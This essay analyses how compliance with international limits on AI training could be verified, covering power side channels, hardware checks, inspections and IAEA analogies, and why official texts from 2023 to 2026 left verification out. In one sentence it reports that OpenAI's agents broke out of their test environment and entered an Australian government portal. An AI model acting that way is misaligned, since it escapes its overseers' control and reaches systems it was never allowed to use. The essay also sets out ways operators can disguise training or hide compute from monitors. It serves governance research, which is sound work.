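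Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 chip. The probe took 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained or ran one of 17 openly available models or did one of 25 other things, including sitting idle. They trained a program to classify the recordings as training, ordinary use of a finished model, or work unrelated to AI. It was right 97% of the time on models left out of its training data. Training was identifiable mostly by the brief change in power use when the chip updates the model's weights.

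Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings in which they tried to disguise training as ordinary use in four ways. They prepared the program with three disguises at a time and tested it on the remaining one. It detected at least 99% of the training for three of the disguises, but 48% to 88% for the hardest one to detect. Adding a rule aimed at the weight update raised that to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

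These results are good, but the experiment was small. It used models with between 4 billion and 21 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models have, and a single chip, which cannot show how thousands behave together. Gargiulo and Kulp also did not try every possible disguise. At a 3% error rate, an agency that took one five-second recording a day from each of 30,000 chips would get about 900 wrong answers daily, so it would have to combine many recordings before accusing anyone.

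A meter on a whole data centre's power supply would be much less intrusive than a probe on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the rhythm of a large training run. About once a second, the chips switch from calculating, which takes a lot of power, to exchanging results, which takes less. The rhythm drifts as chips overheat or slow down, so Kimpson and colleagues used a sonar technique for tracking a drifting signal. They needed only two readings a second.

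In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute windows, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of the runs. In small-scale tests, training an equally good model with that disguise took roughly two to four times as much compute. If the same held at the frontier, the 96-day run in the example would take between six months and a year. But the researchers had no measurements from a real data centre, and other computing work with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm.

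#### Power is a poor measure of the amount of work

Recognising training is easier than measuring how much computation took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, explain why with a simple energy budget:

total energy = declared operations × energy per declared operation + hidden operations × energy per hidden operation + overhead

An outside power meter records only total electricity use. The energy needed for an operation depends on the type of calculation and the chip's settings, both of which the operator controls. A few energy-intensive operations can therefore use as much power as many efficient ones, so the operator can hide computation by reporting the former while running the latter.

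Kimpson and colleagues measured that difference on Nvidia's older A100 chips. In the worst case, the power record could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's maximum output in the declared type of calculation. An operator who matched the expected energy use could hide at least 41%. When inspectors could re-run the declared work and impose further restrictions, the worst case fell to 5.9%.

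If the 41% held for the example's 30,000 chips, an operator could secretly reach the cap in about 94 days, almost as fast as in an open run. At 5.9%, it would take nearly 22 months. Newer chips may behave differently, but a power meter works best alongside other evidence.

### Checking records and building checks into chips

To bill their customers, cloud companies already record which chips each one uses and for how long. Inspectors could use these records to spot a customer approaching a compute limit without seeing the customer's code. The records are less useful when a company trains models on its own chips or works with its government to deceive inspectors.

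Scher and Thiergart describe a stronger version in which a data centre keeps a log of everything its chips do. Inspectors re-run a sample of the logged work and check that they get the same results. They then add up the hours they cannot account for and check whether these would be enough for a forbidden training run. Re-running work requires the code and data, which developers guard closely, so it would have to take place in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order".

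*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) concerns recording the data that enter and leave a group of chips, with the aim of reducing the need for processors that both sides trust. The record commits an operator to one account of what happened, but inspectors would still have to establish whether the work in that account was allowed.

Hardware checks could do some of this automatically. One design puts a secure processor beside each AI chip to save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it connects to. The processor destroys the chip if someone tampers with the device. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that one version could be ready in less than two years and might fit existing chips. In 2026 Kimpson and colleagues wrote that the tamper-resistant readings and trusted monitoring software needed for on-chip checks "do not yet exist".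 IFP, an American policy institute, recommends building a fully verifiable data centre, which would be a good place to test which methods work.

A limit on connections between groups of chips might be ready sooner. Chips in a large training run must exchange huge amounts of data, far more than the little text sent in answering a user's question. Scher and Thiergart suggest, for example, giving 128 chips fast connections to one another but only a slow one to the outside. The group could then serve customers but could not contribute efficiently to a larger training run. Inspectors would need to visit and monitor the equipment but would not need any code.

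### Asking the people who do the work

Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblowers to be effective for checking a wide range of claims. Employees may know about a hidden site, a false record or a switched-off safeguard that no sensor would detect. This also makes interviews and whistleblowers useful against the problem that worries Brundage, where a company quietly drops a safety feature to speed up its research. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include whistleblower protections.

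Iraq's weapons programmes show that informants can be useful but also dangerous to rely on. Hussein Kamel, who had run the programmes, defected in 1995, which led Iraq to hand over a large collection of documents and admit much more about its biological weapons. A few years later, an Iraqi informant in Germany falsely claimed that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, and the United States used his claim to justify its 2003 invasion. An AI inspection agency would need physical evidence to support what informants told it. It would also hear less from countries where people could be imprisoned for speaking to foreign inspectors, and smaller projects would have fewer potential informants.

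### Testing the finished model

Model evaluation is the only method discussed here that directly tests what a model can do. Government institutes already evaluate models, but an agency verifying compliance with a treaty would also need to confirm that the developer had handed over the real model and not a weaker version, and both sides would have to keep their secrets during the test.

Some AI chips have a protected area that runs only code both sides have approved. Scher and Thiergart say this could show that the model under test was the one the developer was using, without revealing its weights. They warn that current chips may not withstand an attack by a powerful state.

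The tests themselves are a weaker part of inspection. A tester who gets a model to break into a computer has shown that it can, but a failed attempt is only weak evidence that it can't, because another tester might have prompted it better. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) supports compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release. It also asks governments to invest in the science, expertise and secure facilities needed to interpret the results reliably.

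Britain's AI Security Institute has found risks "emerging earlier, during AI development itself" (*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, 2026). This makes evaluation harder still, because inspectors who saw only finished models would be too late to catch those risks as they emerged.

### Which IAEA tools carry over?

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examines 24 tools that the IAEA uses to judge whether a state is keeping its promises, and looks for an equivalent of each in AI development. She considers how technically complex each equivalent would be, whether it would need several countries to cooperate, who would want to use it and how soon they could start. She discusses three of the tools in detail.

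| IAEA tool | AI version | Krawec's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Database of public information | News, patents, research papers and chip shipments in one place | High |
| Voluntary reporting by states | Developers publish more about compute, incidents and outside audits | Medium |
| Itemised list of nuclear material at a site | Confidential list of all hardware in a data centre | Low for now |

The database does best because nobody has to give permission for it. At the IAEA, software gathers articles and other public material twice a day, and analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day sorting them. Independent researchers could build something similar for AI, but it would leave large gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, working from public sources, had located the facilities that house 15% of the world's frontier AI chips, although it looked only for large facilities.

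Developers already report some information voluntarily in the documents they publish with new models, but this depends on their goodwill. Krawec gives hardware lists a low rating because they need an international body with the power to demand them. That is a good reason to doubt that the lists could be in use by next year, but not an argument against creating such a body. The lists would not be difficult to write, since data centre operators know what equipment they have.

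Many of the other nuclear inspection tools do not carry over directly to AI because they measure nuclear material. The plutonium North Korea presented in 1992 contained clues about how it had been made, which exposed a false declaration. A chip keeps no comparable record of its past calculations once its memory is cleared.

Comparing independent sources may be the IAEA practice most useful to an AI agency. The IAEA checks what a state declares against what inspectors measure and what others publish or report. An AI agency could do the same. If an operator declared that 30,000 chips were idle while the site drew 42 megawatts, inspectors would know that something was wrong, even if they could not tell what from either figure.

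### Can inspectors check without learning secrets?

Kozyulin's most serious objection is that inspections could expose secrets. Inspectors who measure a training run could also learn how a company organises its most valuable process, how quickly a country can assemble computing power, or which data centres do military work. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover an AI model's structure and weights. A sensor installed to detect training might therefore help someone steal the model.

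Coarser measurements could reduce this risk. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their program worked almost as well with 256 times fewer readings. The meter that Kimpson and colleagues simulated needs only two readings a second for a whole data centre. An agency could also let a sealed device analyse the signal and report only whether it had found forbidden training. The IAEA already keeps states' declarations confidential, and an AI agency would have to do the same with hardware lists.

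Daley wants negotiators to require this separation, which he calls "filterability". The inspected country should be able to check what the agency collected, what it kept and whom it told. He cites research that measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow tasks, but says nobody knows whether the methods would work against a determined state. Even harmless-looking records might reveal more when someone analyses them years later with better AI. A country that fears this will offer less data, and the resulting uncertainty will lead the other side to demand more access.

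He illustrates the politics with the nuclear test ban talks of 1963. The United States wanted inspections because scientists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and Washington asked for seven. Each government based its number on how much uncertainty it could accept rather than on science. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

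The claim that AI "cannot be verified" often assumes that verification requires certainty, a standard no agreement can meet. No method described here would prove that a country has no hidden training run, but the IAEA cannot prove a complete absence of hidden nuclear work either. These methods are more useful to a government that wants a good chance of catching a large violation early, provided it can get inspectors and equipment into the data centres.

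### Limits worth agreeing on

Better sensors will not help if the leading states do not want limits. Craig Martin and Michael Kelly argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Their follow-up a day later, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Just Security, 2026), proposes how to govern the technology. If they are right about the two countries' interests, the choice of limit becomes very important, because neither country can rely on restraint it cannot observe.

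A limit on the size of training runs, or on the number of chips at a site, passes that test better than a ban on a line of research or on a dangerous ability. Daley examines a milder agreement, in which the United States and China would have to declare every training run above a certain size in advance and let others monitor it. Both could continue to develop AI, but neither would be taken by surprise. He thinks this is plausible only if neither country expects a small lead to become permanent, because a country that did would have little reason to warn its rival.

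Inspectors would also have to find a violation early enough for other countries to respond. Daley points out that if inspectors discover a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model, other countries get no warning. An inspector who visited once a year would have only about a one-in-four chance of arriving during the 96-day run in the example. A meter that could reliably detect the run after a day would leave about three months to respond.

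## Why official texts left out verification and compelled access

Between October 2023 and February 2026, governments issued a series of joint texts on AI. They did not use any of these texts to ask anyone to verify what frontier developers do, or to give anyone a right to see a model against its developer's wishes. Inspectors could have started by counting chips, so immature methods cannot be the whole reason why governments avoided inspections.

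In October 2023 the Group of Seven issued the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for developers. Two days later, at Britain's AI summit, 28 countries and the EU endorsed the UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The AI Seoul Summit produced a leaders' text, the *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024), and a ministers' text with more signatories, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024).

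UN member states adopted the *Global Digital Compact* in September 2024. A year later, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set up the scientific panel and the policy dialogue. The AI Action Summit in Paris issued its *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* in February 2025, and a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 produced a declaration that more than 80 governments endorsed.

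| Text | Strongest power mentioned | Words on testing, access or verification | Leading states that joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima Process code, 2023 | Voluntary evaluation, with a promise of monitoring | "independent external testing measures"; "monitoring tools and mechanisms" | United States |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Voluntary evaluation | "systems for safety testing"; "evaluations" | Both |
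| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | Voluntary evaluation | "exchange or joint creation of evaluations" | United States |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | Voluntary evaluation | "credible external evaluations" | United States |
| Global Digital Compact, 2024 | Standards | None on outside checks of AI models | Both |
| AI Action Summit statement, Paris, 2025 | None of its own | A reference to earlier "voluntary commitments" | China |
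| UN General Assembly resolution, 2025 | Scientific assessment | None; the panel works by "synthesizing and analysing existing research" | Both |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Standards, voluntary | None on access; shared tools and benchmarks for countries that want them | Both |
| September 2026 call | Verification | "enable verification"; "sufficient access to assess risks" | Neither |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Verification, with nobody assigned to do it | "and verification", in some versions | Neither |

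None of the ten official texts includes compelled access. Before September 2026, governments went no further than voluntary evaluation. Their language was strongest in Seoul in May 2024 and weaker in every text of the next two years, so they were not moving steadily towards verification.

The ministers in Seoul wanted proposals for risk thresholds ready before the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contains none. The Seoul ministers also promised frameworks only for models that are "commercially or publicly available", which leaves out any model a company keeps for its own use.

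### Where governments used stronger words

The Hiroshima code comes closest to an exception among the early texts. In it, the Group of Seven governments committed to develop proposals for "monitoring tools and mechanisms" that would help companies "stay accountable". This could have led to outside checks, but the result was a voluntary questionnaire in which companies describe their own practices. The OECD launched it in February 2025.

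A less obvious exception is in the Global Digital Compact, outside its AI section. In the section on online safety, governments called on technology companies to commit to "auditable public reports" and on social media platforms to give researchers access to data for studying misinformation. These requests are not binding, but UN diplomats were evidently willing to write "auditable" and "access" into a consensus text when the companies concerned were American and Chinese. In the AI section, they did not ask for audits, and they used "access" only to mean helping countries obtain and use AI, not letting outsiders examine a developer's models.

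The EU went much further in 2024, when it wrote compelled access into its AI Act. The table omits the Act because it is a law, not a diplomatic declaration. But the Act shows that 27 governments with a common legislature and a large market could agree on compelled access two years before the September call.

### Eight explanations and a test

Several explanations could account for the omission, and most are compatible with one another. One way to compare them is to ask which obstacles had weakened by September 2026, when verification first appeared in a joint text.

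| Explanation | What should have changed before verification appeared | Had it changed by September 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| The developers are foreign | More countries have frontier developers of their own | No |
| Governments depend on American technology and protection | They depend less | No |
| Inspection would reach their own firms and secrets | They have less to hide, or inspectors can protect secrets | Hardly |
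| Governments disagreed on the risk | More leaders are alarmed | Yes |
| Consensus drafting removes the strongest clause | Supporters write a text without the objectors | Yes |
| Voluntary access seemed enough | Voluntary arrangements visibly fail | Partly |
| The methods were immature | Methods become usable | Partly |
| The UN's advisers had not recommended an agency | They recommend one | No |

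One episode cannot establish why official texts left out verification and compelled access, because several things changed in the same few months. An explanation that does not fit this episode may still account for an earlier text, so the documents also need to be checked.

### What the drafts show

The published drafts of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* show that negotiators did not delete a verification clause from its AI sections, because those sections never contained one. The zero draft, which opened the negotiations in April 2024, proposed a scientific panel, an annual dialogue and a fund. The first revision, in May, replaced the dialogue with a contact group of officials responsible for AI safety, who would have met once a year. The second revision of the *Global Digital Compact* (2024), dated 26 June, replaced the contact group with an annual dialogue again, this time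 among member states.

Negotiators did weaken much of what the drafts contained, and they did the same to the 2025 resolution that set up the panel and the dialogue:

| Subject | Earlier draft | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| The panel's reports, in the Compact | Every six months, with "early warning" if necessary | Assessments, with no schedule and no early warning |
| Common rules, in the Compact | "interoperable norms, safety standards as well as risk management" | "sharing best practices and promoting common understanding" |
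| Money, in the Compact | A fund with a target of $100 million at launch | A request for "innovative voluntary financing options" |
| What the panel studies, in the resolution | "opportunities, risks, capabilities, and impacts" | "opportunities, risks and impacts" |
| Follow-up, in the resolution | Negotiations on a declaration | Consultations on "common understandings" |

The change to the panel's subject mattered because it left the panel with no reason to ask developers for unpublished material. In the zero draft of the 2025 resolution, quoted in a comment by the International Chamber of Commerce, a business federation (ICC, 2025), the panel would have assessed AI's "capabilities" through "timely and adaptive outputs". By June, in the second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), negotiators had removed the word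 "capabilities" and confined the panel to summarising existing research.

The follow-up clause changed several times during the negotiations. In June, negotiators wanted a chapter on AI in a later review of the Compact. According to CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), the third revision provided for consultations on a separate AI governance resolution. In July, the fourth revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) replaced this with negotiations on a declaration. The adopted text provides only for consultations. Either a resolution or a declaration would have given supporters of verification a text to amend.

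The UN's silence procedure favours governments that want less in a text, because a draft counts as agreed only if no government objects before a deadline. More than ten states objected to the Compact under this procedure, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024). On the day of the Compact's adoption, Russia and a few allies proposed an amendment against UN interference in states' domestic affairs, but the General Assembly voted by a wide margin not to consider it. Any government that objects to foreign inspectors could make the same sovereignty argument.

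The United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* (2025) reports that negotiators went through the zero draft five times and the first revision three times in 2025. A covering letter shows that the two ambassadors running the talks built the second revision from members' edits and, where members disagreed, from "bridging proposals" (United Nations, 2025). On 17 July they put the fourth revision under a silence procedure, which meant it would be agreed unless a member objected by 1 p.m. the next day (Chan Valverde's notice to delegations, 2025). The UN General Assembly adopted a weaker text without a vote in late August, so at least one government probably kept pressing for changes after the deadline.

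Consensus drafting therefore weakened these texts, but the drafts do not support the claim that it removed verification. The drafters may have left inspections out from the start because they expected objections. This explanation is plausible but remains conjecture, since such a decision would leave no trace in a draft.

#### Texts without the United States or China

The two texts that mention verification are the only two in the first table that neither the United States nor China joined. This fits the idea that supporters had to write without the objectors in order to include verification. But both texts date from after the incidents of summer 2026, so alarm over those incidents could explain the pattern equally well.

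Two other texts provide limited evidence about the role of leading states. In late September 2026, with alarm at its height, the United States and China agreed on a channel for reporting incidents but left out verification. This suggests that alarm is not enough to secure verification when a leading state is negotiating. The Paris statement of February 2025 is evidence against attributing the omission to a leading state's involvement, because the United States refused to sign it and it still did not mention verification. However, the French hosts presumably wanted an American signature until the end, so they may have drafted it with Washington in mind.

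Britain and the US both declined to sign that statement, but their stated reasons differed, so a refusal did not necessarily reflect a wish for less regulation. HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* quotes a British spokesperson as saying that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and reports that Britain also thought it did not do enough on national security. ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reported that JD Vance, the US vice president, had told the summit that too much regulation could hold the industry back.

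### Foreign developers, domestic secrets

The early texts tied governments' roles to where the developers were based. On the second day of the Bletchley summit, ten countries, the EU and a group of AI companies agreed on a separate statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). In it, governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outsiders evaluate frontier models "developed within their countries". Other countries where a company releases the model might be told the results, if the testers thought it safe to share them. The Seoul ministers likewise limited their role to models "developed in our jurisdictions".

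Sixteen companies included this division in the commitments they made in Seoul, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces. If they could not publish details, they would share them with "trusted actors", including their "home governments", meaning those of the countries where they are headquartered. A UK government press release confirmed that they would also take advice from those governments, where appropriate, on which risks were intolerable. Nine of the sixteen companies are American. The arrangement gave no definite role to countries like Norway or Kenya, which had no company on the list.

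The record supports the view that governments treated oversight as the home state's responsibility, but it does not show that they were unable to include verification in official texts because the developers were foreign. The EU gave itself access to foreign companies' models, and the UN asked foreign social media platforms for data. In September 2026, the developers were still based in the same countries, yet the signatories of the text published by the President of the Republic of Finland asked for "qualified evaluators" with access and did not distinguish between home states and others.

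Some middle powers had companies of their own to protect. Six of the sixteen companies in Seoul came from Canada, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The best evidence that such companies influenced a government comes from Europe. In November 2023, about two weeks after signing the Bletchley Declaration, France, Germany and Italy jointly argued that the EU should let developers of general-purpose models regulate themselves through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. France had Mistral AI and Germany had Aleph Alpha, and both companies feared heavy rules. The three governments lost that argument the following month.

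If domestic AI companies had decided governments' positions, the four governments that have them should have stayed out of the September call. France and South Korea were missing from the launch list, but Canada and the United Arab Emirates signed. Germany also signed, two years after Aleph Alpha had stopped competing at the frontier. This fits the explanation, but Germany could have changed its mind for many other reasons.

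Concern about commercial secrecy is easier to find in the texts. Under the Hiroshima code, companies that report on risks should "safeguard intellectual property rights". In Seoul, companies reserved the right to withhold "sensitive commercial information" if publishing it would do more harm than good. Because these clauses limit what companies publish, they are weaker evidence of objections to confidential inspections, where an inspector could see a secret without revealing it.

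Earlier arms control negotiations show that secrets make inspections harder to negotiate, but that governments that want inspections can negotiate rules for them. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because it feared that visits would expose companies' confidential information. Yet inspectors have visited commercial chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention since the late 1990s, following rules that the chemical industry helped shape.

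### Immature methods, voluntary access and the UN's advisers

Governments had good reasons to start with less than verification. At Bletchley they acknowledged that evaluating models properly was "a complex technical challenge". Even Belfield, who proposed an agency, left inspections until last in his plan. He wrote in September 2024 that the institutes and standards bodies were still working out the technical details of their tests.

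The difficulty explains why governments did not impose a duty to accept inspectors, but it is a much weaker explanation for why they did not fund research into verification in any of these texts. At Bletchley they agreed to invest in "evaluation metrics" and "tools for safety testing", which measure what a model can do. They could have started a programme on checking compliance in the same paragraph, much as seismologists began work on detecting nuclear tests 18 years before serious treaty negotiations.

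By September 2026 researchers had better ways of recognising AI training from its electricity use, but they had tested them only on single chips and in simulations. The leaders did not cite this work. Their phrase "enable verification" may reflect a view that the tools still need developing, but this is a guess based on the wording alone.

Relying on voluntary access also seemed reasonable in 2023. Britain had just founded its institute, and the leading companies attended the Bletchley summit and promised to cooperate. In Seoul they went further and committed not to release a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds, though the companies themselves would set the thresholds and judge whether they had crossed them. In February 2025, governments in Paris only noted the "voluntary commitments" of the earlier summits.

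These texts show that governments relied on voluntary access, but not whether ministers thought it was enough or merely all they could get. Voluntary access was tested in 2026, when Anthropic decided which governments could examine Claude Mythos. Britain could examine the model and did not join the September call. Most of the signatories could not examine it, but neither could many governments that did not sign. The signatories still relied on companies to let evaluators in, so even if they had lost some faith in voluntary access, they had not found a replacement for it.

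#### The advisers reported too late

The role of the UN's advisory body is the easiest to check because it depends on dates. The body first met in autumn 2023 and published its final report on 19 September 2024. The Hiroshima code, the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul texts all came before the report. In Seoul, leaders wrote that they "look forward to the final report", so they knew advice was coming but could not have been following it. The UN published its zero draft of the Compact five months before the report, and members adopted the final version three days after it.

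The advisers could at most have influenced the later texts. A cautious diplomat could have cited their earlier recommendation against an agency at that stage in 2025, but the resolution does not mention it. The recommendation also cannot explain the change in September 2026, because nobody had replaced it by then. The advisers had left room for a stronger institution if the risks became more serious. The signatories could fairly have argued that this had happened, but they did not do so in their text.

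### Was the obstacle disagreement on risk or dependence?

Two possible explanations remain for why every early text left out verification. Governments may not have believed the danger was serious enough, or they may have believed it was but feared offending the country that supplies their technology and often their defence.

#### The case for disagreement on risk

At first sight, the Bletchley Declaration is evidence against the view that official texts left out verification because governments disagreed. The 28 governments that endorsed it, including those of the United States and China, accepted that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm, but they proposed no checks. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) described their agreement as "a shared consensus on the opportunities and risks of AI".

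Agreeing that a disaster is possible, however, commits governments to little. At Bletchley, they also wrote that the relevant capabilities were "not fully understood", and their first priority was to study them. In Seoul, ministers wanted more "empirical data" on models that act on their own. Governments had not agreed on how likely a disaster was, how soon it might happen or whether it deserved more attention than other problems.

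Speeches to the Security Council in September 2025 suggest that middle powers had other concerns, few of which laboratory inspections would address. Britain's deputy prime minister warned of miscalculation in war, and Sierra Leone's foreign minister focused on military AI without human oversight, according to Newsday. Algeria's foreign minister said that only 10 of the African Union's 55 members had adopted the necessary regulations. That same week, a group of experts that included senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic asked governments for binding red lines by the end of 2026. Guatemala suggested red lines in the Council, but no joint text followed.

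A year later, OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environment and entered an Australian government portal. Governments now had incidents to discuss, where the warnings of 2025 had been forecasts. Alarm is the only one of the eight conditions that clearly changed in the months before the call and could have changed what leaders wanted. Governments had always been free to write a text without Washington and Beijing, so something else must have made 20 of them want to.

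#### The case for dependence

Middle powers still depended on foreign AI. Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025) announced a proposal by Bengio and others for mid-sized economies to build frontier models together. They warned that countries without their own models or chips would have to choose "between dependence and weakness". Three months later, the Chatham House paper *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) described global dependence on American and Chinese technology as "unavoidable". In June 2026, an American export order cut foreign users off from two leading models.

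Verification entered a joint text three months later, which should not have happened if dependence had been the main obstacle. The list of signatories is also evidence against this explanation. Estonia and Latvia signed, although they rely on NATO, and so on American forces, to deter Russia. France was not on the list, although it has its own nuclear weapons. American allies in Europe and Asia had also defied Washington on a smaller matter in February 2026, when they voted in the General Assembly to appoint the members of the scientific panel. The vote passed by 117 to 2, with the United States against.

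Dependence can also have the opposite effect, because a government that has just lost access to a model through a foreign decision has a new reason to want shared rules. Since dependence can explain both signing and not signing, the explanation is hard to test, which is a reason to be careful with it.

This explanation fits the wording better. The signatories wanted UN members to "explore" an institution, but none of them offered to admit inspectors or set conditions on hardware or market access. Seven weeks later in Paris, with companies taking part, governments assigned verification to nobody and let developers keep their existing testing arrangements. Leaders who were alarmed and free to act would probably have asked for more.

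British politicians have occasionally said they fear that regulation would lose them access to AI models or the cooperation of the companies that make them. Jonathan Reynolds, a minister, gave the risk of losing access to new models as a reason against a British AI law. When Britain declined to sign the Paris statement in 2025, an unnamed Labour MP told reporters that the country had little choice but to follow the United States, and that American companies might stop working with its safety institute if it seemed too restrictive. This evidence is limited, because Reynolds was talking about a national law and the MP was a single anonymous source.

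The cautious verb "explore" may have a more innocent explanation, such as haste or the need to suit very different governments. Diplomats also often start with it when they have no design to propose. The Paris wording could have come from the companies that signed it, regardless of what the governments wanted.

#### How far the evidence goes

The most likely explanation is that governments were not alarmed enough to include verification in official texts until 2026, and that dependence then limited what alarmed governments were willing to ask for. The timing supports the first part fairly well, but alarm alone was not enough. Britain's foreign secretary had compared AI with the atomic bomb before the launch and France's foreign minister did so soon after, yet neither country was on the launch list.

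The argument about dependence is more speculative. It rests on cautious wording and a few remarks about other decisions, and no signatory has said publicly that fear of American retaliation weakened the September call. The published drafts show what negotiators changed, but not who asked for each change. No drafts are available for the summit declarations or the two texts of late 2026. A memoir or a leaked draft could still overturn this account.

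The next UN text will be a better test, because the United States and China will both be entitled to take part. In 2027 the co-chairs of the second UN dialogue must consult governments on "common understandings" about AI governance. The results will feed into a review of the Compact, at which the General Assembly may decide whether the panel and the dialogue continue. If alarm is as high as in September 2026 and the text still omits verification, the presence of the two leading states will explain the omission better than doubt about the risk.
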